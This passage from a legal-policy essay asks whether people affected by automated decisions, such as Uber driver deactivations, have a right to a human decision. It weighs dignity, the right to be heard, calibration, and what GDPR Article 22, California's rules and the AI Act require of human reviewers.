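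One justification for the right to a human decision is dignity. When software deactivates a driver because a score passed a threshold, he loses his livelihood without anyone having considered him. Many people find this insulting in a way that an unfavourable human decision is not. But an employee who approves hundreds of deactivations a day hardly considers him either, so dignity supports a right to have someone consider the case rather than just approve the decision.

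Human review also gives people a chance to be heard. The driver knows that his passenger asked for the detour, and a person who listens to him may learn something that better software would not have revealed. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, studied how people would want to dispute automated decisions, using loan approval and the detection of illegal holiday rentals as examples. In one experiment, explanations and appeal procedures made the process seem fairer, while human oversight had no clear effect. A later study did find that human intervention made decisions seem fairer, and its results suggested that people care about more than who makes the final decision. Her interviews also showed that people seldom contest a decision alone, because they depend on officials and others to help them understand what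 happened.

The demand for reasons is a weaker argument for a *human* decision, because a program can display the route and the rule it applied, just as a simple program could have explained a Robodebt debt. But the driver may still lack somebody who can withdraw a reason once the driver has shown that it is bad.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the whole population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and harm to society at large. He concluded that none of them justifies the right in general. He proposed instead an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which he thought would usually deal better with worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

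A score is calibrated, in the statistical sense, if about 90% of the drivers it rates at a 90% risk of fraud are committing it. Calibration alone is not enough, because if 2% of all drivers cheat, a program that gives everyone a score of 2% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help Uber distinguish the cheats from the honest drivers. The right Huq proposes therefore also needs some standard of accuracy.

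It has considerable advantages over a right to a human decision, since some reviewers add more errors than they remove. An auditor testing calibration may also discover that the program wrongly flags drivers throughout a city with extensive roadworks, a pattern that an employee looking at one driver at a time could easily miss.

But suppose the program gives 1,000 drivers a 90% risk of fraud and 900 of them are cheating. The score is well calibrated, but that doesn't help the 100 honest drivers who have lost their income. Each may have an explanation that would clear him, and he needs someone with the power to act on it. A single driver also can't test the calibration without the records of thousands of others. He would depend on a regulator or a joint lawsuit like the one PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing against Uber.

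The right to be heard is therefore worth keeping where the person is likely to know something important that the record lacks. This does not always require a human to decide first. If the software suspends a driver at noon and he can explain himself by two o'clock to someone who can reinstate him, he has lost little. The case for having a human decide first is much stronger when the deactivation is permanent, or when the driver would run out of savings before his appeal is decided.

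### A judgment or a signature

The worry that people will simply sign off on automated decisions is older than the GDPR. When it proposed an earlier version of the rule in 1992, the European Commission warned that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision maker gives it too much weight and abdicates his own responsibility. Yet rules like Article 22 and California's also give organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little, because most of the duties don't apply to a system with a genuine reviewer.

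California's three requirements make the pretence harder. To count as human involvement, a clerk must understand the score, see other information and be able to change the result. In a March 2025 draft, the AP added that reviewers must have the authority to overrule the computer and use that authority when they should. British ministers, however, can define meaningful human involvement by regulation. They could set a high standard, or they could lower the standard for departments like the one testing the Universal Credit model.

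A job description cannot show whether a reviewer exercises judgment, so a court needs evidence of what she did. The Amsterdam appeal judges looked for such evidence but had no examples or figures for drivers whom the Kraków team had contacted after a warning and a temporary block. If, for example, the team had examined 500 suspensions, spoken to 300 drivers and lifted 120 suspensions, Uber could have shown that someone had looked at more than the flag, though not that the team had lifted the right suspensions. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the AI Act sets a minimum time for each case or requires an organisation to publish how often its reviewers change the outcome.

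California's requirements also leave out independence, which mattered greatly in the Horizon cases. A reviewer may have full formal authority but know that her manager counts how often she uses it. The platform work directive is better because it protects overseers from dismissal and discipline for doing their job.

Even an honest and independent reviewer can do little if the rule itself is at fault, as SASSA's definition of income was. Suppose a company removes every driver whose average rating falls below 4.5, and a driver has 4.4 because several passengers marked him down for refusing to speed. Under the AI Act, a reviewer must be able to disregard or reverse the *output*, but the output here is correct, since his average is 4.4. To keep him on the platform, the reviewer needs permission to depart from the company's policy, and a company that allows this has to accept that another reviewer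 might treat the next driver differently.
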